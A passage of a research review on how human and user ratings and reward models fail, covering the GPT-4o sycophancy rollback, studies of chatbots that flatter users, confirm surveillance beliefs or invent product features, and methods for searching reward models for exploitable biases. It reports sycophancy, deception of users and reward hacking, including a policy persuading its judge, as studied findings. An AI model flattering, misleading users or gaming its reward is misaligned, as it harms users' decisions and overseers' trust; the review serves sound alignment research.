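Together, these experiments give a developer a list of places to look. A condition is "well supported" if more than one comparison found an effect in the same direction, "mixed" if there is some direct evidence but also a serious gap or a conflicting result, and "conjectured" if no experiment described here has tested it.

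| Condition | Status | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The judge sees a wrong AI verdict with its reasoning | Well supported | Jain and colleagues, with and without a bonus |
| The work is beyond the judge's expertise | Well supported | Recchia and colleagues; the meiosis error in Dong and colleagues |
| The judge lacks evidence | Mixed | Quotations helped new raters but not practised ones |
| The response uses confident wording | Mixed | One direct test of tone; unclear results for stated confidence |
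| The response agrees with a prior belief | Mixed | Consistent patterns, but nobody assigned the beliefs at random |
| The error is small or sits inside routine work | Mixed | Dong and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| The judge is short of time | Conjectured | Argument only |
| The error is unlike those people make | Conjectured | Argument only |

The evidence on confident wording goes back to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024). The researchers had models write responses in more and less assertive styles, then compared the factual errors that crowdworkers reported with those that more careful expert annotators found. Crowdworkers were less likely to notice errors when the tone was assertive. The researchers also found early signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, as one would expect if assertiveness wins approval.

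Jain and colleagues tested the effect of showing a confidence level, such as "low (65%)", next to the AI's verdict. Raters who saw a wrong verdict with its confidence level did significantly worse than unaided raters, while those who saw only the wrong verdict did not do significantly worse. But adding the confidence level to the full reasoning didn't make raters do worse. A number that is usually accurate may also affect readers differently from a tone of voice, since they can take it as a warning as well as a reassurance.

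For missing evidence, the status in the table refers to how much supplying evidence helps. The simulated robot hand showed that approval can fail when evidence is missing, but it is still uncertain whether people use extra evidence well when they get it. The freelancers could search the web for twenty minutes per question and still missed the evidence they needed.

The effect of judges' prior beliefs is hard to separate from the effects of related factors. Carro and colleagues found that people with a false general belief were more likely to accept specific false claims that fitted it, but those people may also have known less about the topic. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the relevant belief, that the AI is usually right, was true. An experimenter could isolate the effect of a false belief by giving a random half of the judges a false but plausible briefing, then asking all of them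 to judge the same responses.

The most surprising gap is that none of these experiments gave different judges different amounts of time for the same items, even though so many accounts of bad ratings blame time pressure. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a large volume of AI-written research would push reviewers to work faster and miss more. The closest evidence concerns effort. Offering double pay raised unaided accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong, though it made no significant difference overall. Slower work may therefore help with errors that a careful rater can find. It would have done little for the twelve experts who watched the meiosis video, since the one who commented on the mistake lacked knowledge rather than time.

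## What users' ratings show at the time and afterwards

The judges in those experiments knew it was a test, and a wrong verdict cost them a bonus at most. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner will live with the outcome, may already hope for a particular answer, and doesn't have to rate the response. If they do give it a thumbs-up, they usually do so before acting on it.

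Users know facts about their own lives that no paid rater could look up. Because they have a stake in the advice, they also have more reason than a paid rater to care whether it is sound, but more reason to like it if it takes their side.

Letting users choose whether to rate distorts the totals. If two-thirds of users are satisfied, and satisfied users rate twice as often as dissatisfied ones, the developer sees 80% thumbs-up instead of 67%. Users may also rate an answer before they find out it is wrong. A shopper who approves the £100 answer for the coat learns at the till that it costs £112, and few people would go back to the chatbot to change their rating.

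### Ratings of conversations that could mislead

The most direct evidence on real users comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. They call this distortion potential. They measured potential rather than actual harm because one can seldom tell from a transcript what a person values or what they did next.

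The sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as routine coding help, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a grader that always answered "mild" would fail it only on severe cases.

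To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues ran the same grader on 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of these a thumbs-up, which is the baseline below. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the frequencies of severe cases, which come from the unrated sample.

| Kind of distortion potential | What happens | Severe cases | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate where it apparently took effect |
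|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms or supplies false or unfounded beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | The user hands over decisions or words that express their values | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

In severe cases of the first kind, Claude told users they were right to think they were under surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and treated technical glitches as proof. In the second, it called users' partners toxic or narcissistic after hearing one side. In the third, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and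 under 1% of those about software development. A developer looking for regions where users' ratings are unreliable would therefore do well to start with personal advice.

The higher ratings do not show that users preferred these responses to better ones because, as Sharma and colleagues stress, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They also point out that each rating applies to a whole conversation, so someone may have pressed thumbs-up for a useful paragraph and ignored the rest.

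The people who rate are also self-selected. Pressing either button shares the text of the conversation with Anthropic, which might deter people with private troubles, especially those dissatisfied with the response. In the earlier example, two-thirds of users are satisfied. If satisfied users were three times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones in personal conversations, but only twice as likely elsewhere, personal conversations would show 86% thumbs-up against 80% elsewhere, even though users were equally satisfied in both.

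Timing is another possible explanation. The thumbs-up rate rose from 73–76% in late 2024 to 81–84% from June 2025 onwards, and distortion potential became more common over the same period. Sharma and colleagues compared the risky conversations with a single baseline for all fourteen months, so the risky ones would look slightly better liked just because more of them came late. The effect is probably small. If risky conversations were twice as common from June 2025 as before, timing would raise their thumbs-up rate relative to the baseline by a little under one percentage point.

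So the ratings are weak evidence that people prefer being misled. They are stronger evidence that people don't notice or don't mind, because users who noticed and minded should have given lower ratings.

### When the advice had taken effect

The way the researchers identified cases explains part of the contrast in the table's last column, where people seem to have changed their minds once they had acted. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they looked for signs there. For actions and value judgements, the signs often included regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. Conversations selected partly for regret will naturally have low ratings. For false beliefs, the signs included a user adopting the belief, and people who have just adopted a belief have no reason to complain about it.

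In the unrated sample, only 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and only 0.018% showed signs that the user had taken a distorted action. None showed a distorted value judgement taking effect, so the low ratings for that kind come only from the rated sample and may rest on few cases. Sharma and colleagues consider their counts a lower bound, since a person who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

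The result for false beliefs holds despite these objections. Some users came to believe in conspiracies and appeared to act on these beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most of these users kept believing them. Their ratings stayed above the baseline. A developer who waited for users to complain later would have learned little about these errors.

### Would a reward model favour the same responses?

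High ratings affect a chatbot only if training rewards the responses that users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues tested whether it does, using a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They sampled 32 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to elicit distorting responses. They then used best-of-n sampling and counted how often the selected response supported the distortion.

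The share barely changed as n rose to 32, and the preference model neither rewarded nor penalised such responses overall. The test could have missed a larger effect, because the grader sometimes gave different labels to responses with no apparent difference, which obscures any trend, and because 32 responses provide almost no evidence about flaws in the extreme top scores.

Strong preferences on individual prompts can also be hidden by a flat average. In one of the paper's examples, a parent asks whether to give in to a toddler who is screaming because the television is off. Both responses advise holding firm. One gives direct orders and scores 1.25, while the other adds that the parent knows the child best and scores 0.56. If the standard formula for converting scores to win rates applies, the direct response would win about 67% of comparisons.

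Users' ratings and this preference model therefore reward somewhat different things, probably because the model learned from more than momentary satisfaction. This makes the weight given to each signal important. Suppose a flattering response scores 1 point lower than a frank one on a developer's main reward, but 2 points higher on users' thumbs. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and thumbs have 20%, the flattering response scores 0.4 lower overall. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 higher, and training begins to favour it.

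### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this appears to have happened at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

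OpenAI published two accounts within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes an attempt to improve the model's default personality and concludes that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second adds that OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

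The company had four kinds of evidence about the new model before the launch:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, who unknowingly compared versions through their thumbs, choices and usage, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and did not name sycophancy.
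- No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI acted on the users' approval despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial could not have served as an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training reward. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence with a good chance of having different errors from the reward. OpenAI cites users' feedback among the signals that made the problem clear within two days of the full release, but doesn't say what form it took. The form matters because users can write that the chatbot praises everything, but can't convey that with a thumbs-up on one flattering reply.

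On the Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer some users an early version for comment. The first account also includes a plan to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and let users choose among several personalities. That choice may suit different tastes, but it won't protect a user who likes flattery and picks a flattering personality.

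This is the best-known case of users' approval making a deployed chatbot worse, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a version of the model trained without the thumbs signal. Memory may also have contributed. To find out how agreement affects ratings, researchers have to vary the agreement and keep everything else the same.

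### Experiments on flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this with 2,405 people in the United States. They first showed that sycophancy is common. They tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

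In two of their experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes. They read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum's verdict, and rated it on a seven-point scale. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference the flattering version made.

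| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, users rated the flattering chatbot modestly higher. The width of the reported interval suggests a roughly 59% chance that a random user of the flattering chatbot would rate it higher than a random user of the other chatbot would rate theirs. A preference of that size is enough for an optimiser to increase flattery, provided nothing else in the reward counteracts it.

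People didn't seem to recognise the flattery. They called the flattering and the critical chatbots objective about equally often. One reason may be that models rarely say outright that the user is right. Stanford's news report on the work (2026) gives the example of a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship.

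In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a reply came from a person and the other half that it came from an AI system. Although the replies were identical, people rated the supposedly human one 0.64 points higher. The label made no significant difference to how far flattery changed their view of the dispute, so people who trusted the AI less were no better protected from its flattery.

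The live chats don't establish that users prefer flattery to balanced advice. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Many people would give a low rating to a chatbot that condemned them, and some of them would be right to. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took attempts at neutrality as agreement.

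It is also hard to say which responses were wrong. Outsiders had judged the imagined disputes, but the participants had no stake in them. People did have a stake in the live chats, but the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody ruled on them, so some users who felt more in the right may have been correct. Even the forum's verdict is only a proxy for true value, because it comes from strangers who heard one side. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a reply to a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect a different amount of agreement in each role. They note that their result also held when they used paid crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline.

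### Ratings collected after the outcome

Shopping is a cleaner test, because a product either has the feature a customer needs or lacks it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' specifications. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the shopper had decided what to buy and seen a simulation of how the purchase turned out. A larger AI model played the shoppers during training.

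Liang and colleagues argue that the usual rating, given right after the conversation, depends on a forecast. The shopper must guess how the purchase will go, and the chatbot can raise the rating by making that guess more optimistic. In their example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the other chatbot in the comparison admitted that none did.

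The researchers scored each decision by its true value to the shopper: −1 for buying something without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and, for a suitable purchase, the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. During training on immediate ratings, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose while this score fell. The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also keep or return the item.

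| Result for human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots look equally good in the first row, but people advised by the first chatbot would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Immediate ratings rose with true value among people who used the more honest chatbot, but showed no significant relation to it among those who used the misleading one. So a developer could find that users' ratings track true value for the current model, train on those ratings, and end up with a model whose ratings no longer track it.

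Buyers could give accurate later ratings more easily in the experiment than they could in real life, because the researchers told every buyer the one fact that mattered, immediately and correctly. Buyers didn't have to live with a television for a month or work out whether the chatbot was to blame for a disappointment. Liang and colleagues accept that simple simulations won't capture long chains of cause and effect.

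They also argue that the simulation need not be perfect, since the chatbot's words to the customer cannot influence it. This prevents the chatbot from improving its score by deceiving the customer, but errors in the simulation can still distort training. If the simulator overrates a brand of television, training will favour chatbots that recommend that brand, even if they deceive no one.

### Regret as an independent check

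Regret can serve as an independent check on immediate approval because the two go wrong in different ways. It catches cases where a response turns out to be false or unwise and the user finds out, such as the false claim about 8K or a drafted message that the user wishes they had not sent.

Ratings given afterwards still miss whatever the user never discovers. Liang and colleagues' set-up contains two such errors. A buyer who pays £1,000 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs £500 loses half the value of the decision, but learns only that the television meets the requirement. A person who buys nothing because the chatbot wrongly said that nothing was suitable receives no further information. People who believe in conspiracies are the more serious case, since a good enough false belief also gives them a reason to dismiss the evidence against it.

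Regret can be mistaken. Some people regret sound advice because they had bad luck, but these errors average out over many cases. Other errors remain even in a large survey. For example, if honest advice to end a bad relationship brings months of misery before things improve, nearly everyone surveyed in the first month will regret taking it. People may also blame a chatbot for an outcome that any choice would have produced, or defend a choice because they sacrificed so much for it.

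Using regret as a reward would still favour errors that users don't discover. Suppose a bad script and a flattering falsehood each earn 1 point of approval at the time, and a user who later discovers the error takes off 3. If users discover 60% of the bad scripts, a script earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 on average. If they discover 5% of the falsehoods, a falsehood earns 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Training would remove the bad scripts and keep the falsehoods, and developers could mistake the low rate of regret for success.

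Regret is therefore more useful for auditing a model than for training it, and even more useful if someone first tells users what they would not have found out alone. Showing the buyer the price of the other television, for example, would reveal a loss they would otherwise have missed. This requires a source of facts outside the conversation. Such sources exist for prices and specifications, but seldom for a quarrel that only one person has described.

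### Do users simply want to defer?

A more innocent explanation for the high ratings is that people often ask a chatbot to decide for them, and may be pleased when it does. Anthropic observes that users in the risky conversations actively asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and seldom objected to what they got. Sharma and colleagues say that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They add that deference need not harm anyone, since patients defer to doctors and children to parents.

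The explanation fits some of the examples. A parent who asks what to do during a child's tantrum may be better off with a plain instruction than with a reminder that they know their own child. Where both responses recommend the same thing, a preference for the direct one could be a sound judgement about usefulness. Approval would then agree with true value, and the region would be classed as unreliable only because the grader counts delegation as a risk whether or not the advice is good.

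The argument that users wanted to defer works less well for false beliefs. Someone who asks "am I crazy?" and hears that the surveillance is real wanted to know something and got a wrong answer. They were not delegating a choice they would rather avoid. Liang and colleagues' shoppers did not want to defer to a chatbot that invented features either, given how many returned what they had bought. Accuracy matters more when people do want to defer, because they have given up the chance to catch mistakes.

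For actions and value judgements, the ratings fit both explanations. An experiment could distinguish between them by randomly giving people who ask for a decision either a direct answer or one that leaves the choice to them, with the same advice in each. Some weeks later, researchers would ask which kind they want next time. If most of those who got the direct answer still wanted it after seeing how things went, it would be hard to argue that their thumbs-up had been a mistake.

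## Searching reward models and preference data for errors before training

Regret comes after the harm, but a reward model can be tested before any policy is trained on it. Developers can write as many responses as they like, score them, and look for bad ones that score well before a policy learns to produce them. They can search the preference data used to train the reward model in much the same way.

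### Testing one feature at a time

Most of these searches follow the same steps:

1. Propose a feature that might win approval without making a response better.
2. Write pairs of responses that differ only in that feature.
3. Score both responses in each pair with the reward model.
4. Keep the feature if it moves the score in the same direction across many pairs.
5. Check against an independent judgement of quality whether the feature really adds nothing.

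On the coat question, a developer might suspect that tidy steps earn too much. Four responses are enough for a first look. With invented scores, they might come out like this:

| Answer | Terse | Tidy steps |
|---|---|---|
| £100 (wrong) | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| £112 (right) | 1.4 | 2.6 |

In the reward model's scores, tidy steps add 1.2 points whether the answer is right or wrong, while getting the sum right adds only 0.5. Some bonus for tidiness is reasonable, because steps help a reader check the sum, but this one is so large that the tidy wrong answer scores 0.7 points higher than the terse right one. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, that gives the wrong answer about a 67% chance of being preferred.

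A result from one question could be a fluke, so the developer repeats the test on other questions. If a feature has no effect, there is about a 2% chance that the version with it will score higher in at least 15 of 20 pairs. A developer who tests a hundred such features should therefore expect about two to pass, so any feature that passes needs a second test on new pairs.

Pairs that differ in only one way are hard to write. Adding steps also makes a response longer, so the 1.2 points might be for length. Padding the terse answer to the same length without adding steps would help to separate the effect of the steps from the effect of length.

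### Getting a model to propose the features

People who test features by hand find only the ones they think of. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, or explainers, to suggest features instead. An explainer is given a request and two responses that a reward model scored differently, and describes behaviours that might account for the gap. Another model then edits both responses, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one. It changes as little else as possible and leaves any mistakes in place. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

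He and colleagues trained the explainer first on 4,825 examples that GPT-4o had labelled, then on 4,000 pairs for which they had used the edits to check its own suggestions. They tested it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, and 38 to 48% of its explanations passed both edits. The pass rate was 35 to 38% when they asked GPT-4o directly, and 19 to 23% when they chose explanations from a fixed list of attributes.

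So even after training, more than half of these plausible explanations failed. Passing is also fairly weak evidence, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If an edit with no real effect moved the score up or down at random, an unsound explanation would pass both edits by luck a quarter of the time. If sound explanations also always passed, a pass rate of 44% would mean that about 25% of explanations were sound and 19% passed by luck, so roughly four in ten passes would be false alarms. Repeating each edit in several wordings would reduce that share.

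One of the paper's examples resembles the coat question. A user asks for v in the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. One response works through the steps and arrives at 24, while the other states 4, with 95% confidence. The right answer is −1. The reward model scored the worked solution higher, and the explanation "provides a step-by-step explanation" passed both edits. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.6. The edits show that this reward model rewards steps even when they lead to a wrong answer. They can't show that it should reward steps less, since steps are often useful.

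To look for faults in particular, He and colleagues took 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They kept explanations that passed both edits and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered them, which left six:

- padding that repeats the same content
- polished or technical-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details back to them
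- bringing in neighbouring topics that nobody asked about
- more definitive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

At least one of these could be a false alarm, because a stated range of uncertainty is useful when it is accurate. A developer would have to check the numbers before calling the reward for it a fault. The last step is the weakest part of this search, because a model rather than a person decided which explanations had little to do with quality. The sample of fifty pairs is also small, and would more often than not miss a pattern that occurs in 1% of pairs.

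He and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model by adding the six features to responses that people had rejected and training it to keep rejecting those responses. On RewardHackBench, a test of exploitable preferences, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the discovered faults accounts for only 2.5 of the 8.5 points. Targeting them helped more on JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% with ordinary data.

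### Looking for cues in the preference data

A developer can also search the comparisons directly. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model read batches of examples without their labels and write a line of code to test for each cue that might predict the label, such as a response having more than 300 words. They run the code on every example and keep the cues that predict the label both in one part of the data and in a part they held back. A full run on one large dataset cost less than $10 in model fees.

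The method was designed for text classifiers, but the paper also applies its search stage to RewardBench 2, a collection of chosen and rejected responses that developers use to test reward models. The table lists some of the cues the search found. Its last column is derived from the odds ratios in the paper.

| Part of the benchmark | Cue | With the cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | 82% rejected | about 42% rejected |
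| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | 89% chosen | about 24% chosen |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | 86% chosen | about 21% chosen |
| Factuality | Section headings | 47% chosen | about 24% chosen |

A strong cue is not necessarily a fault. The right response to a dangerous request is often a refusal, and refusals tend to contain apologies. Long responses lost here, contrary to the usual worry that raters favour them.

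Other results are more clearly false alarms. In one part of the benchmark, naming a Hogwarts house from the Harry Potter books multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 3.6, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to noise from the choice of topics. In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate cues survived. They point out that this part may contain no cues, or only cues that a line of code can't express. Flattery and reasoning errors are both hard to express that way.

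A genuine cue in the data does harm only if a model learns to use it. For classifiers, UNMASK has a further stage that edits the cue out of an example, keeps the meaning, and measures whether the model's prediction changes. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of ten cues and RoBERTa on six. In film reviews, words such as "stupid" predicted a negative label very well, but removing them hardly affected the classifier, and none of the 13 cues that Ravuru and Srivastava tested there mattered. They did not run this stage on a reward model, so their results do not show whether reward models use the RewardBench 2 cues.

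In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to the differences between paired responses. This type of network represents each example with a few features drawn from a large set, and a language model can then describe those features in words. Across seven preference datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what a less transparent model could predict about people's choices. Users of the public chatbot arena LMArena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. The safety part of RewardBench 2 has the opposite pattern, so a reward model trained on one set would fail on the other, though neither pattern shows which refusals were right.

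### Rewording answers that should keep their rank

Developers can find some errors without anyone judging quality. Rewording two responses without changing their meaning should not change which one scores higher. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a test of four reward models based on this principle. A program finds the five places in each response where rewording would affect the score most, and GPT-4o rewrites them. The process repeats until the ranking flips, up to a maximum of 15 times.

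The test used comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data that the reward models had at first ranked the same way as people. Rewording reversed the ranking in 31 to 53% of them. A cruder method, adding a warning to the better response and an endorsement (such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users") to the worse one, reversed 27 to 76%.

When an edit reverses a reward model's preference between two answers, the reversal proves an inconsistency only if people would keep their own preference after the same edit. That is plausible when the edit only swaps in synonyms. It is less certain when the edit adds a label calling the better answer harmful, because a hurried rater might believe the label.

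Running fifteen rounds of rewriting on every pair would be slow, so the paper also offers a detector. A sparse autoencoder represents a reward model's internal activity as 16,384 features, and a small classifier uses them to distinguish original pairs from pairs whose edits reversed the ranking. For rewordings aimed at one of the reward models, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% when it used the raw activity instead. Accuracy was above 90% in most of the other settings.

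When Claude did the rewriting instead of GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 72.5%. The classifier had presumably learned to recognise GPT-4o's style as well as instability. Its ranking of the pairs was affected less than its cut-off. The chance that it rated a random edited pair as more suspicious than a random original fell from 99% to 90%.

False alarms would be a problem in ordinary use, where unstable pairs may be rare. Suppose that 1% of pairs are unstable and the detector has the same error rate on stable and unstable pairs. About 85% of the pairs it flagged would be stable if its accuracy were 94.6%, and about 97% would be stable if its accuracy were 72.5%. The more accurate detector would still be useful for sorting, because it would flag only about 6% of all pairs and catch 95% of the unstable ones.

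Tests of this kind will not expose a stable error. A reward model that gives the wrong answer of £100 high marks however the rater words the steps will pass, because its scores are consistent.

### Letting an optimiser do the searching

The searches above start from existing responses. An optimiser can instead search for whatever scores highest, as training will. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to do this for agents that move about in an environment. Before the agent acts, their method uses a learned model of the environment to generate sequences of behaviour. It looks for sequences that the current reward model scores very high or very low, sequences whose scores are uncertain, and sequences unlike earlier ones. A user labels these, and the reward model is trained on the labels. If the user labels a high-scoring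 sequence as bad, the developer has found an error before the agent could act on it.

Their experiments tested the method with simulated users on a simple navigation task and a car-racing game. The method corrected cases in which the agent would have exploited the reward model. However, the simulated users made no perceptual errors, so the experiments did not test how the method performs when people misread what they see.

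With a chatbot, the policy can generate the hypothetical behaviour itself. Suppose 0.1% of its responses contain a bluff that the reward model always scores highest. Someone who reads one random response to each of 200 requests has an 18% chance of seeing the bluff. If they instead read the highest-scoring of 64 responses to each request, they still read only 200 responses but should see the bluff about 12 times.

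A limited search finds only the errors that a limited optimiser would reach. Best-of-n sampling moves a policy by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats of KL divergence. To match a training run that drifts by 5 nats, the search needs about 400 responses per request, and to match 10 nats, about 60,000. For longer runs, it makes more sense to do a short stretch of reinforcement learning and then inspect the result. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) recommend either method for checking a repaired reward model. They suggest using at least two starting policies from different model families and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

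For very short responses, a search can be exhaustive. In 2025 Brian Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, and the models ranked the answers quite differently. There are far too many possible longer responses to score them all. A search that goes beyond what the policy would plausibly write also tends to find oddities that matter little in practice, such as the improbable high-scoring strings that Kwa and colleagues found.

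Someone then has to recognise the errors that the search finds. Researchers discovered that a policy had learned to refuse requests and persuade its judge to approve because they read its outputs. Refusals are easy to spot, but a reader who mistakenly adds successive percentages would find nothing wrong with the top-scoring answers to the coat question. Inspectors need calculators, source documents and time, or they will miss the mistakes that they and the reward model both make.

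### Did the raters share the error?

Having people and the reward model judge the same matched pairs can show where an error comes from. If only the reward model makes the error, it belongs to the modelling gap and calls for more comparisons of the right kind. If the raters make it too, it belongs to the judging gap and calls for better judging conditions or different raters.

If both responses in each pair are equally good but one is padded, an unbiased judge would choose the padded one half the time.

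| Raters choose the padded response | Reward model's average predicted probability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | The reward model added the error |
| 70% | 70% | The reward model copied the raters' error |
| 70% | 90% | It copied the error and exaggerated it |
| 70% | 50% | It missed the raters' error |

The last case is harmless only until a more accurate reward model replaces this one.

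The second column has to hold probabilities because rankings would be misleading. If a reward model scores the padded response 0.85 points higher in every pair, it predicts that the padded response will win 70% of the time, which matches these raters. But it also ranks the padded response first in every pair, so a developer who counted rankings would conclude that the model had introduced an error that it learned from the raters.

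The same problem affects the filter in He and colleagues' search, which kept explanations only where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. If raters favour padding in 70% of pairs, a faithful reward model will disagree with them on the other 30%, and padding will turn up as a candidate fault. The filter can find the fault, but it doesn't show whether the raters or the reward model introduced it.

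A reward model's rate of disagreement with human raters is hard to interpret. Raters differ among themselves and sometimes click the wrong button, so even a perfect model of the average rater would reverse some of their choices. In *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, AAAI 2025), a reward model reversed the human choice on 26% of pairs in parts of a dataset where AI labellers also disagreed with the humans. Many of the mismatches came from ambiguous examples. The four reward models in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* ranked 26 to 47% of the harmlessness comparisons the opposite way from people.

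The same paper reports a clearer result for pairs with known answers, built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two of the strongest open reward models scored the truthful answer above the false one in only 28% of pairs, and a safety-trained model did so in 14%. Random guessing would average 50%, so the errors can't be random. Some of them may be mistakes in the answer key, because an automatic measure of similarity to a reference decided which answers counted as false. No humans judged these pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters would have made the same choices.

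The clearest way to show that a bias did not come from raters is to train reward models on the same comparisons but build them on different language models. Developers usually build a reward model by further training a language model, and the reward model inherits some of that model's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (January 2026), Brian Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about warmth and community. The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical, so the raters cannot have caused it. This difference in values is not obviously an error, since there is no answer key for how much a response should stress achievement. But a developer who audits only the preference data will miss part of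 what the reward model rewards.

### Can developers remove errors one at a time?

Lamparth and colleagues argue that fixing known faults one by one can move the problem elsewhere. The features that reward models overrate tend to occur together, so when a developer stops rewarding one, the optimiser may exploit another.

The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a strong open reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The largest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who relied on a multiple-choice test would have concluded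 that the penalty shortened responses without doing any harm.

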